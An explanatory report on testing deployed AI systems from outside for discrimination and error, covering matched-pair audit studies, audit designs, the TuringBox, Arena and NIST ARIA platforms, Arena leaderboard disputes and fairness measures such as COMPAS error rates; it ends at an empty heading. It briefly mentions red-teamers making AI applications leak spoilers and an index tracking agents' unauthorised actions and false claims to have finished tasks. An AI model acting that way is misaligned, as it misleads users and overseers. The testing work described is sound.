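# Testing deployed AI systems from the outside: platforms, crowds and automated probes for measuring discrimination and error

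## What outside testing of AI systems is and where it came from

Outside testing is the study of an AI system by people who neither built it nor run it. They choose inputs to send to the system, record its outputs, and infer from them how it treats different groups of people or how often it makes errors.

Suppose an employer uses a screening model, a program that scores job applications and passes the best ones to a recruiter. A tester submits two copies of an application that differ only in the name, Emily Walsh on one and Lakisha Washington on the other. Each copy is a *probe*, a single test input. Together they make a *matched pair*, two probes that are identical except for the characteristic under test. Here that characteristic is race, as far as a name can signal it. Race is a *protected characteristic*, an attribute on which the law restricts unequal treatment; sex, age and disability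 are others. If the model passes Emily's application and rejects Lakisha's, the tester has weak evidence that the name mattered. Some models give different answers to the same input on different runs, so the tester sends hundreds of pairs.

This tester has *black-box access*, which means they can send inputs and see outputs, but can't see the model's code, its training data or its weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine what it does). A structured test by someone who neither built nor controls the system is an *external audit*. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023) point out in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* that outsiders usually have black-box access to search engines, but rarely to the systems that banks, employers and governments use.

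Job applicants deal with a *deployed system*, which is the model plus the hidden instructions, filters, memory and other software tools around it. An employer's website might delete names before the model sees an application, in which case a name-based gap that a tester finds in the bare model would not affect applicants. The website might also add a crude filter, and the bare model would then look better than the product. Settings matter too. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US campaign group, tested Amazon's face-recognition product, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have used the 99% confidence threshold that Amazon recommended for public-safety work. The ACLU answered that it had used 80% because that was the default. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021)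 recounts the dispute and argues for testing a system as people really use it, which seems right if the aim is to find out who is harmed.

### From landlords to adverts

Outside testing is decades older than the software it is now used to test. Vecchione and colleagues trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when US civic groups and researchers gathered evidence of discrimination together. They had to rely mainly on persuasion because no statute yet protected civil rights. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. The two accounts are largely compatible, because the department relied on community groups and local researchers to carry out its large studies.

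Urman and colleagues describe a small experiment from the early 1970s that shows the full design of outside testing. Pairs of observers, some white and some from an ethnic minority, visited 25 apartment houses with flats to let. They posed as couples and told the same story about themselves. White pairs were told 80% of the time that a flat was available, while minority pairs were told this less than half the time.

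No two live testers differ only in race, so researchers matched them on height, dialect, dress and even hairstyle, and trained them for days. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, list the problems that remained. Testers knew the purpose of the study and could act on it, perhaps without meaning to. They were also expensive, so a study could afford few pairs, and one badly matched pair could skew the result.

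In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers with invented résumés instead of people, sending nearly 5,000 in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago. For most adverts, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés and randomly gave one of each kind a distinctively Black name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not recognise as such.

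Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points, or about 50% more callbacks for the white names. The same résumé carried a white name in some applications and a Black name in others, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. For 83% of the adverts, no applicant got a call, so the measured difference comes from the remaining 17%. In similar tests where favourable outcomes are rare, most probes will probably be rejected whatever name they carry.

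Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they had measured only callbacks and could not convert their result into a gap in hiring or pay. They also acknowledged that they had varied names rather than race itself. Some employers may not have noticed the race a name was meant to signal, and Black applicants with less distinctive names may fare differently.

In 2022, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, reported a much larger version of the experiment, with 83,643 applications sent to 108 large companies and up to four pairs for each vacancy. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of about 2.1 percentage points was somewhat smaller than in the earlier study, but it was only 9% of the Black contact rate, compared with 50% in that study. Much of the difference between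 those percentages arises because employers in the 2022 study contacted far more applicants from both groups.

The larger change was that researchers could identify individual companies that discriminated, whereas earlier studies had mostly estimated how common discrimination was in a market. Kline and colleagues aimed to test 125 vacancies at each company, each in a different county, so that the quirks of individual managers would average out. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a statistical rule under which they expected no more than about one of the 23 to be a false positive. They also found that the racial gap varied little between the outside firms whose software ran the companies' hiring websites, and took this as a sign that screening algorithms were probably not behind the differences between companies.

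Outside testers had begun to target software itself about ten years earlier, more or less by accident. Adam Tanner, a colleague of the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, typed her name into a search engine to find an old paper, and an advert appeared asking whether she had been arrested. She never had been, and the company behind the advert held no arrest record under her name. A search for Tanner's own name brought up an advert from the same company with no mention of arrest. After hours of further searches, he guessed that the adverts varied by race. Sweeney did not believe him and set out to test his guess.

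For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 full names of real people on two websites. She chose first names given mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. On Reuters.com, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of one company's adverts for Black-identifying names and 48% of those for white-identifying names, so an advert for a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to contain it. Dustin, a mostly white name, was one exception, drawing arrest adverts in 81% of searches on one site and all searches on the other.

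Sweeney's experiment was less controlled than the résumé studies. Bertrand and Mullainathan could put any name on any résumé, but Sweeney's names belonged to real people, and an advertiser may have had its own reasons for treating one name differently from another. She could rule out the most obvious reason, because the adverts appeared whether or not the company held an arrest record for the name. She could not tell whether the company or Google was responsible. The company might have supplied harsher text for some names, or it might have supplied the same text for all of them and Google's system then learned to favour whichever version people clicked. The company said that it gave Google the same text for groups of last names, not first names.

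### Five designs

Sandvig and colleagues set out in 2014 to adapt the audit study to internet platforms. They noted that a housing study in the 1970s sent testers to many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, while a study of an algorithm usually targets a single company. This is partly because each platform needs its own test software and partly because a few companies dominate; Google's share of searches was as high as 98% in some countries. Such a study is closer to investigative reporting than to a survey, and the company being tested has a strong incentive to resist it. Their paper describes five designs for these studies.

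In a *code audit*, the researcher obtains the program's code. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of SABRE, the American Airlines booking system, which placed the airline's own flights ahead of better ones until 1984, when US regulators ordered booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Reading the code can expose a deliberate rule like that, but it misses harm that arises only when the code runs on data. Code is also unlikely to contain an explicit instruction to reject people who are not white.

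A *user survey* asks people what the system showed them, or asks them to share their searches and results. It captures what real users get without disturbing the platform. But the researcher assigns nothing at random, which makes it hard to show cause, and the sample may contain too few people from the group of interest. People also misremember. In other fields, self-reports have differed from measured behaviour by as much as 50%. Software that records the screen automatically solves the memory problem but not the other two.

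*Scraping* means sending a platform many automated requests and saving the replies. A journalist at The Atlantic used it to count 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix. Scraping collects a lot of data cheaply, but the requests do not resemble those of a person with a history on the site, so it can miss results that the platform tailors to individuals.

In tests with *simulated accounts*, which the literature calls sock puppets, software poses as users who differ in one chosen respect. This method is the closest to the résumé experiment, and it can cover subjects that real people are reluctant to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. However, each fake user is a guess at what a real one looks like to the system. The false activity may also disturb the platform under study. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) uses a separate label, "carrier puppet", for accounts whose effects may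 carry over to real users.

In a *crowdsourced audit*, recruited people run assigned searches or play assigned roles and hand over the results. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five, in large part because US computer-misuse law seemed less likely to apply to a paid person than to a script. It can draw on real people in many places at once, but it costs more than software and gives the researcher less control over what each person does.

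The boundaries between designs have shifted a little since Sandvig and colleagues described scraping as a design in which the researcher manipulates nothing. A tester may now send matched pairs of probes to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the system. The *access route*, meaning the channel through which the tester reaches the system, is the same as in scraping. But the test is a true experiment, because the tester controls the only difference between the two probes.

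### Two meanings of "audit"

Social scientists use "audit" to mean a controlled field experiment on discrimination, in which the researcher changes one thing, holds everything else constant and sees whether the decision changes. People who study algorithms use the word much more broadly. Vecchione and colleagues found it applied to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including accuracy tests, attempts at reverse engineering and plain observation of outputs. Bandy's literature review defined an audit as an empirical study of a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behaviour, and only 21 of the 62 studies that met this definition were mainly about discrimination. Sandvig and colleagues contributed to this broad usage by counting code reading and user surveys as audits alongside experiments, though they acknowledged that they were stretching the term.

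A reader who learns that a system "passed an audit" needs to know which kind of audit it was, because the two kinds can produce different results. For example, a screening model might never receive applicants' names but mark them down for gaps in employment. It would treat both members of every matched pair alike, so a social scientist's audit would find nothing. If women in the applicant pool had more such gaps than men, the model would still reject more women, and a study that compares outcomes would detect this. However, someone can always object to such a study that the groups differed in some relevant way.

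Strict control also has a drawback. Some critics, cited by Vecchione and colleagues, argue that race and gender are not labels a tester can swap while everything else about a person stays the same. If they are right, an experiment that varies only the name captures just a small part of what it is meant to measure. That is a good reason not to read too much into a null result. It weakens a positive result much less, because something is wrong if the name alone changes the decision.

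### What the tester lacks

An outside tester does not know how the model works and sees only its answers to the questions somebody thought to ask. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) notes that the inner workings of much AI are opaque even to professionals. The developer therefore partly shares the tester's handicap, but can at least look up the training data and hidden instructions. Black-box tests can show that a name changes a decision without showing why, as in Sweeney's study. Experiments on human decision-makers have the same limit, since Kline and colleagues could not say which company policies produced the gaps they measured.

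The tester also does not control when the system changes. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) lists the dynamic, short-lived nature of what algorithms show people among the main difficulties of studying it. By 25 March 2013 the adverts in Sweeney's study had disappeared from Reuters.com, although they still ran on other sites, so anyone repeating her searches there would have found none. Comparing matched pairs at the same time gives partial protection, because a change in conditions can affect both members of a pair equally. Callback rates in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment fell after 11 September 2001, but the racial gap stayed the same because the slump affected both kinds of résumé. Such a comparison still describes the system only at the time of the test, and the provider may replace the model the following week.

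Outside tests also leave out the people who really use the system. Testers invent their probes, so the rates they measure are not the rates among users. Suppose a screening model penalises Black names only on borderline applications, where it rejects an extra 10 applicants in every 100. A tester who writes only borderline applications will measure a gap of 10 percentage points. If one in five real applicants in each group is borderline, the gap among real applicants is 2 points. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know who or what was tested to interpret them. The consultancy ORCAA examined an automated assessment tool made by the hiring-software company HireVue and reported no bias. Vecchione and colleagues note that its report gave no details of the data behind that finding, so outsiders could not judge which applicants it covered.

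## What a testing platform does and who runs it

The testers described so far set up their own tests. Sweeney ran her own searches, and Kline and colleagues sent out their own job applications. A testing platform is a shared service that does part of this work for many testers, such as connecting to the systems, storing the answers or computing the scores. Its operator helps decide which systems it covers, how it scores them and which results outsiders see.

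### TuringBox

In 2018, researchers at the MIT Media Lab proposed a platform called TuringBox because they thought too few people were studying existing AI systems. For *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* (Epstein, Payne and colleagues, 2018), they searched the abstracts of 7,241 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and found that the number of papers introducing new models was growing faster than the number that only studied old ones. The count was crude because it sorted papers by phrases such as "we propose" and "we examine". They thought the gap existed because researchers get more credit for building systems than for testing them, and because social scientists, who know how to design experiments, often lack the skills to install a model or use an API.

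TuringBox was meant to have two kinds of user. *Contributors* would upload AI systems, or scripts that connect to systems running elsewhere, and *examiners* would test them. An examiner would create a "box", which the TuringBox website defined as a stimulus, one or more AI systems and a way of measuring them. A demonstration paper, *TuringBox* (Epstein, Payne and colleagues, 2018), describes a box for commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The examiner takes a large collection of texts, replaces a word such as "white" with "black", and compares the programs' scores before and after the change. The texts are the stimulus, the programs are the systems, and the change in score is the measure. An examiner could run this matched-pair test on several companies' products at once without writing any code.

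Epstein and colleagues set five requirements for such a platform:

- Customisable metrics, so that examiners can define their own measures and choose which inputs to use.
- Centralised implementation: everyone tests the same copy of a system, with its settings stated.
- Centralised evaluation, which means running benchmarks from different research communities in one computing environment.
- General compatibility with existing kinds of AI problem and with new ones.
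- Full scope, meaning that the platform can reach systems at three levels of access.

Systems are easiest to access when their code runs on the tester's own machine or the platform's servers. Systems that run on a company's servers and answer through an API are harder. The hardest are systems with no API, which a tester has to observe "in the field" with custom scripts, as researchers had done to study prices on shopping websites. Field access is often the closest to what users get, but it is probably also the most expensive for a platform to maintain, because a redesigned website can break the script.

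Epstein and colleagues scored TuringBox and seven existing platforms against these requirements. Algorithmia, a marketplace for algorithms, met four of the five. Only TuringBox met all five, since none of the others had full scope. But TuringBox was not yet running, so they were comparing a plan with working software.

Contributors and examiners would not pay each other. Contributors would earn reputation points for how well their systems did on accuracy, fairness and other measures, and examiners for the quality of their studies, as judged by other examiners and by contributors. This scheme has two weaknesses. An examiner who exposes a flaw depends partly on the good opinion of the people whose systems have flaws. And although Epstein and colleagues hoped that companies would connect their products to show that they were free of bias, a contributor who expects a system to do badly has little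 reason to submit it.

TuringBox seems never to have opened to the public. Its website said it was "not yet a functional site" and promised a full version soon. The MIT Media Lab now lists the project as archived and its team as past members, but gives no reason. A plausible guess is that the platform needed contributors before it could attract examiners, and offered contributors too little.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

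Arena, which launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, did attract both sides. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Hiding the names keeps the models' reputations from influencing the vote. In TuringBox's terms, the visitor supplies the stimulus and is also the measuring instrument.

Ranking models by their raw win rates would be unfair to any that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that estimates skill from paired contests. It gives each model *i* a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

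P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Arena reports these strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

Suppose model A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 75 of 100, and A and C have never been compared. A's odds against B are 60 to 40, so A is 1.5 times as strong as B. B's odds against C are 75 to 25, so B is 3 times as strong as C. A is therefore 4.5 times as strong as C and should beat it in 82% of votes. If C's score is fixed at 1,000 points, B scores 1,000 + 400 × log₁₀(3) = 1,191, and A scores 1,000 + 400 × log₁₀(4.5) = 1,261.

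Now A and C meet, and A wins only 70 of 100 votes. No three strengths fit all the results, so the software calculates the ones that make the observed votes most probable. A drops to about 1,188 and B to about 1,150. The formula predicts that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 75%, each 5 percentage points off the observed rate. B has lost about 40 points although nobody cast a new vote on it. An Arena score therefore depends partly on which other models are on the platform and which of them have met.

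The formula can also correct for some habits of voters. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had converted into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had supplied the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias to estimate its size and keep it out of the scores.

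However, no such correction would make the ranking a test for discrimination, because Arena's voters do not send matched pairs. If a model gave worse career advice to users with Black names, each voter would see only their own advice, and the model could still rank first.

### The dispute over the rankings

The most detailed criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on records of about 2 million comparisons and covers 243 models from 42 providers. Several of its authors worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena. They began investigating Arena after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

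Singh and colleagues mainly objected to private testing. Arena allowed companies to enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, so a company could try many variants, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. Suppose a company enters 50 copies of the same model and each receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The random error in each score will typically be about 6 points. The highest of the 50 scores will on average be too high by a little over two such errors, or roughly 14 points. In its reply, Arena estimated the gain in this situation at about 11 points.

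Singh and colleagues gave much larger but inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the 100-point figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen how much the variants differed. Arena seems to have the better case on the size of the effect.

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. They did, but a company that is allowed to keep the better of two noisy scores still gains from the noise. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

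Arena's other defence was that new votes after a model's release correct any score that was too high by luck. They do, but a company still gains an advantage by choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That is reasonable if the models Arena's voters prefer also serve everyone else, but the Llama 4 episode gives reason to doubt this. Meta's entry turned out to be a version customised for human preference, and Arena then added the publicly released version. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced Arena's statement that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. He also complained that Arena's first replies to the paper had not addressed cherry-picking.

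The other large complaint was that Arena showed some models much more often than others. Single models from Google and OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while the peak for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, and that 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received less than a third. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

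Showing a model more often makes its score more precise but does not by itself raise it. The provider benefits by collecting more prompts like those on which voters will judge its next model. To measure the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different shares of Arena data and compared them with a fixed rival on 500 Arena prompts. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, and the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test did not improve. Arena pointed out that an AI judge had decided these contests, so the result does not carry over directly to human votes. It still suggests that a model can get much better at Arena's kind of prompt without getting better in general.

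Retiring models can also distort the rankings, though less obviously. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had all but stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. They then ran a simulation with four models in which the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of all four, because its old results still counted but it never faced the new tasks.

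### Arena's rules and money in 2026

Arena changed some of its rules. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), it promises a public list of retired models and says that at least 20% of comparisons will involve only publicly available models. A model that was tested privately keeps a "preliminary" score until it collects enough new votes after release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop before publishing the score.

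Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three. Their central complaint still applies, because Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be the newer version of the rules, still lets a provider test several variants, receive the scores privately and withdraw a model before the test is complete. Arena also still gives providers conversation data from these tests, but the newer text drops a line that let them choose the hidden instructions for their public models.

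Over the same period Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a large business. In January 2026 it raised $150 million in a round co-led by the University of California's investment arm, according to LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. By June its paid evaluation service was earning revenue at an annual rate of $100 million, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net (2026), in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*.

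According to the investment research firm Sacra, AI labs and other businesses pay Arena for evaluations based on the number of prompts and votes they use, so Arena earns more when they test more. Some of its customers are the companies it ranks. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest because bond issuers pay them. Arena's arrangement gives it a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive, though it does not show that any score is wrong.

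Arena also decides what its scores measure, and it has had more to decide since it began using measures other than votes. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, based partly on how they behave in real sessions. One measure, "steerability", was at first scored by whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. This gave models that made more mistakes more chances to pass, and gave no credit for getting things right the first time. Arena changed the definition on 30 September. Eight days later it added an Alignment Index, which covers failures such as unauthorised actions and agents' false claims to have finished a task.

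### ARIA, a government programme

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, announced the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. ARIA tests each application in three ways. In *model testing*, evaluators put prepared questions to the application to check whether it does what its developer claims. In *red-teaming*, people try to make it fail. In *field testing*, people use it under ordinary conditions, and evaluators study what happened.

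For its pilot, NIST invited developers to submit applications for any of three tasks: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals for people with particular needs, and giving travel advice. The pilot was mainly a trial of the test environment, so its results could show little about AI products in general.

In the television task, the layers measure different things. Prepared questions are the same for every application, so they allow a fair comparison. Red-teamers might extract a spoiler in 40 of 100 attempts, which proves that the safeguard can fail but not how often it fails for viewers. Field testing estimates that rate, and might find a spoiler in 1 of every 200 ordinary conversations. Arena's votes and the planned TuringBox boxes each correspond to only part of this sequence.

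The three platforms differ in who controls each step.

| | TuringBox (as planned) | Arena | ARIA pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the systems | Contributors, though examiners can request more | Arena for public models, providers for unreleased ones | Developers who volunteer |
| Who writes the tests | Examiners | Visitors write the prompts and Arena defines the scores | NIST sets the tasks; red-teamers and field users add their own prompts |
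| Who pays | Neither side pays the other | Investors, AI labs and other businesses | The US government |
| Who may publish | Presumably examiners; the plan has no rule on this | Arena, except for private scores; outsiders can analyse the data it releases | NIST |
| What a provider gains | Reputation and easy benchmarking | Publicity, early feedback and conversation data | Feedback from outside evaluators |

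### Do only the cleanest providers volunteer?

One objection to voluntary platforms is that they mostly attract providers whose models have the fewest problems. Suppose 100 companies each sell one screening model, and 30 of the models treat Black applicants markedly worse. If 60% of the companies with fair models join a platform, but only 10% of the others do, it will test 42 fair models and 3 unfair ones. Even if every test is accurate, the platform will report a problem in 7% of models, when the true figure for all 100 is 30%.

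The argument assumes that a provider loses nothing by staying away. Arena is a counterexample, because so many people watch its ranking that a missing company might seem to be hiding something. A provider's consent also matters less when anyone can access its system. Outside testers already query other companies' products, and TuringBox would have let contributors upload scripts to do so.

The large companies take part in Arena and choose which of their variants the public hears about, so selection seems to have moved from which companies participate to which results are published. The number of unpublished attempts behind each entry should concern readers of the ranking more than which companies are absent.

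The objection still largely holds for discrimination. As Urman and colleagues note, outsiders can rarely query the systems that banks, employers and governments use. A platform would need the owner's permission. Few people would notice if the owner refused, and a bad result could help somebody sue. In these fields, a low rate of problems among systems whose owners volunteer them is therefore poor evidence about the rest, unless a law or a large customer requires everyone to take part.

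### Choosing between a shared platform and one's own tools

- If the question is about unequal treatment, the platform must accept the tester's own matched pairs and measure. Arena's public ranking does not, so a tester would need other tools.
- The platform should reach the product that people use. If it reaches only the bare model, a tester may need separate software, such as an open-source tool that sends probes through a chat window.
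- Testers should find out whether the provider will see their probes. If it does, it can train on them, and a repeat of the test will mean less.
- Can the provider withdraw, or keep a bad score private? Who pays the platform? A tester who can't get clear answers should build their own tools or at least check a sample of the results independently.
- A platform that publishes the individual answers along with the scores lets other people find its mistakes.
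- For one system and one test, a short script is usually cheaper. A shared platform starts to pay off with dozens of systems, or with tests that somebody has to repeat every month.
- Testers who don't yet know which failures to look for may do better to ask the public first, through a bias bounty (a prize for finding unfair behaviour) or a site such as WeAudit.

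## Deciding what counts as discrimination or error

Suppose some rejected applicants complain that a screening model treats their group worse than others. They may mean that it passes a smaller share of them, that it would have passed them under a different name, or that it turns away good candidates from their group more often. These complaints need different measures, and a model can look fair on one and unfair on another. It is best to pick the measure before collecting data, because a tester who computes ten measures afterwards and reports the worst can find a problem in almost any system.

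### Turning a complaint into a number

A complaint that too few members of a group get through is about *selection rates*, the share of each group that receives the favourable outcome. If *a* is the rate for the group that the model selects most often and *b* is the rate for another group, then

selection-rate gap = *a* − *b*

impact ratio = *b* / *a*

A complaint about names needs matched pairs. The measure is the share of pairs in which the decision flips:

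flip share = discordant pairs / all pairs

A *discordant pair* is one whose two members receive different decisions. Suppose a tester sends 200 pairs of résumés, and only the white name passes in 20 of them and only the Black name in 10. Then 30 of the 200 pairs, or 15%, are discordant, but the selection-rate gap is 5 percentage points because differences in opposite directions cancel out. The tester should report the count in each direction. Some discordant pairs may also be due to chance, so it helps to know how often the decision changes between two identical résumés.

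A complaint about wrongly rejected candidates is about errors. In hiring, where a "positive" decision means passing the applicant,

false negative rate = qualified applicants rejected / all qualified applicants

false positive rate = unqualified applicants passed / all unqualified applicants

The tester computes each rate for each group and compares the results. In criminal justice, a "positive" is usually a warning about a person, so a false positive harms them, whereas in hiring it helps them.

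| Measure | Needs matched pairs? | Needs a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | No | No |
| Impact ratio | No | No |
| Flip share | Yes | No |
| Gap in false negative rates | No | Yes |
| Gap in false positive rates | No | Yes |

A model can select people from two groups at different rates even when its error rates are the same for both. For example, groups A and B might each have 300 applicants, of whom 150 in group A and 100 in group B are qualified. A model that passes 76% of qualified applicants and 4% of unqualified ones in both groups would pass 114 + 6 = 120 people from group A, or 40%, and 76 + 8 = 84 from group B, or 28%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Whether the model is fair then depends on why fewer people in group B count as qualified, and on who decided what "qualified" means.

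Outside testers seldom know which candidates are qualified, and past hiring decisions are a poor guide because the people who made them may have been biased. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead created résumés whose correct ranking was known. They collected 186 job descriptions and had AI models write, for each job, a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made a weaker version by removing one to three of those qualifications, and a stronger version by adding one to three that the employer preferred but did not require. A candidate who has all of a rival's qualifications and another relevant one should rank higher. The method can't settle harder cases, such as whether a better degree outweighs more experience, but it gives outsiders a correct answer without access to an employer's records.

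### When the same gap passes and fails

The best-known threshold for these measures is the *four-fifths rule*, from 1978 US guidelines. Under this rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

If a model selects 40% of white applicants and 28% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.70 and the model fails. If it selects 90% and 78%, the gap is still 12 points, but the ratio is 0.87 and the model passes. Comparing rejection rates instead makes the second case look worse. There the model rejects 22% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, a ratio of 2.2, while in the first case it rejects 72% and 60%, a ratio of 1.2. A ratio of selection rates seems more natural for a scarce job, and a ratio of rejection rates for something nearly everyone gets, such as a basic bank account. A tester who publishes both groups' selection rates lets readers calculate either ratio.

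Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment gives a ratio of 0.67, well under the threshold. The larger experiment by Kline and colleagues gives 0.92, well over it, even though some of the companies tested did discriminate.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces the 0.8 threshold to legal precedent and tradition, and notes that no empirical evidence shows it marks unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would. The paper also points out that an average ratio can hide a lot of variation. In its example, two scenarios both have an expected ratio of 0.85, but the one with more variable outcomes is over 60% more likely to produce a ratio below 0.8. In the paper's review of studies of hiring tools, 75% of the results had no estimate of variability.

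Averages across many models can also hide low ratios in individual models. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2026) cites a study of a commercial hiring platform that covered about 400,000 candidates and 60 models. The average impact ratios were 0.93 for Black against white candidates, 0.97 for Hispanic against white and 0.98 for women against men. The researchers were affiliated with the platform, but even if their figures are accurate, a few of the 60 models could fall below 0.8 while the average remained 0.93.

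The rule's legal standing has changed quickly. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions to the US government, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its guidelines, including those of 1978, rested on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. On 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards that contain the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC had said earlier that rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Employers can still be liable for *disparate impact*, meaning a neutral-looking practice that falls more harshly on a protected group, because the statute creates that liability.

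Little of this changes the calculations an outside tester makes. The law firm Ogletree Deakins calls comparing outcomes across groups a statistical method rather than a legal theory, and New York City's audit law also relies on impact ratios. But testers should now check the current federal standard before writing that a system with a ratio of 0.75 "fails the federal standard".

### COMPAS: two fair-looking measures that disagree

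COMPAS is a program that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened to them in the two years after they were scored. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
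|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, ProPublica found that COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) as higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). This share, called the false positive rate, was almost twice as high for Black defendants.

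The developer, Northpointe, looked instead at the people COMPAS had flagged. Of these, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Northpointe argued that the scores were therefore *calibrated*, meaning that a given score indicated about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

Both calculations are correct. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the case to argue that auditors can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data unless somebody first specifies what fairness requires. The conflict is not a quirk of the Florida data either. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the quantities are tied together. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends and *v* is the share of its flagged members who do, then

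false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups reoffend at different rates, no adjustment to a program that makes errors can equalise all three of these measures between them: the share of flagged people who reoffend, the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Suppose a program catches 60% of reoffenders in each group, and 60% of those it flags go on to reoffend. In a group of 1,000 where 500 people reoffend, it flags 300 of them and 200 people who do not, so its false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%. In a group of 1,000 where 400 reoffend, it flags 240 of them and 160 people who do not, so the rate is 160 out of 600, or 27%.

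Which measure a tester should use depends on whose complaint the test is meant to address. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares how likely the program is to flag such people, while a judge looking at a score wants to know what it predicts. If the complaint is that the system punishes innocent people of one race more often, the tester needs ProPublica's measure, not Northpointe's, but should still publish the full table so that others can calculate both.

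Both sides relied on official records of new offences rather than direct measures of crime. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, the records treated as correct answers are themselves biased. In a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, which Webster cites, classifiers that looked unbiased on conventional measures still showed a disparity of 10% once the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data. In some conditions, the direction of the measured discrimination reversed.

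### Gender Shades and errors by subgroup

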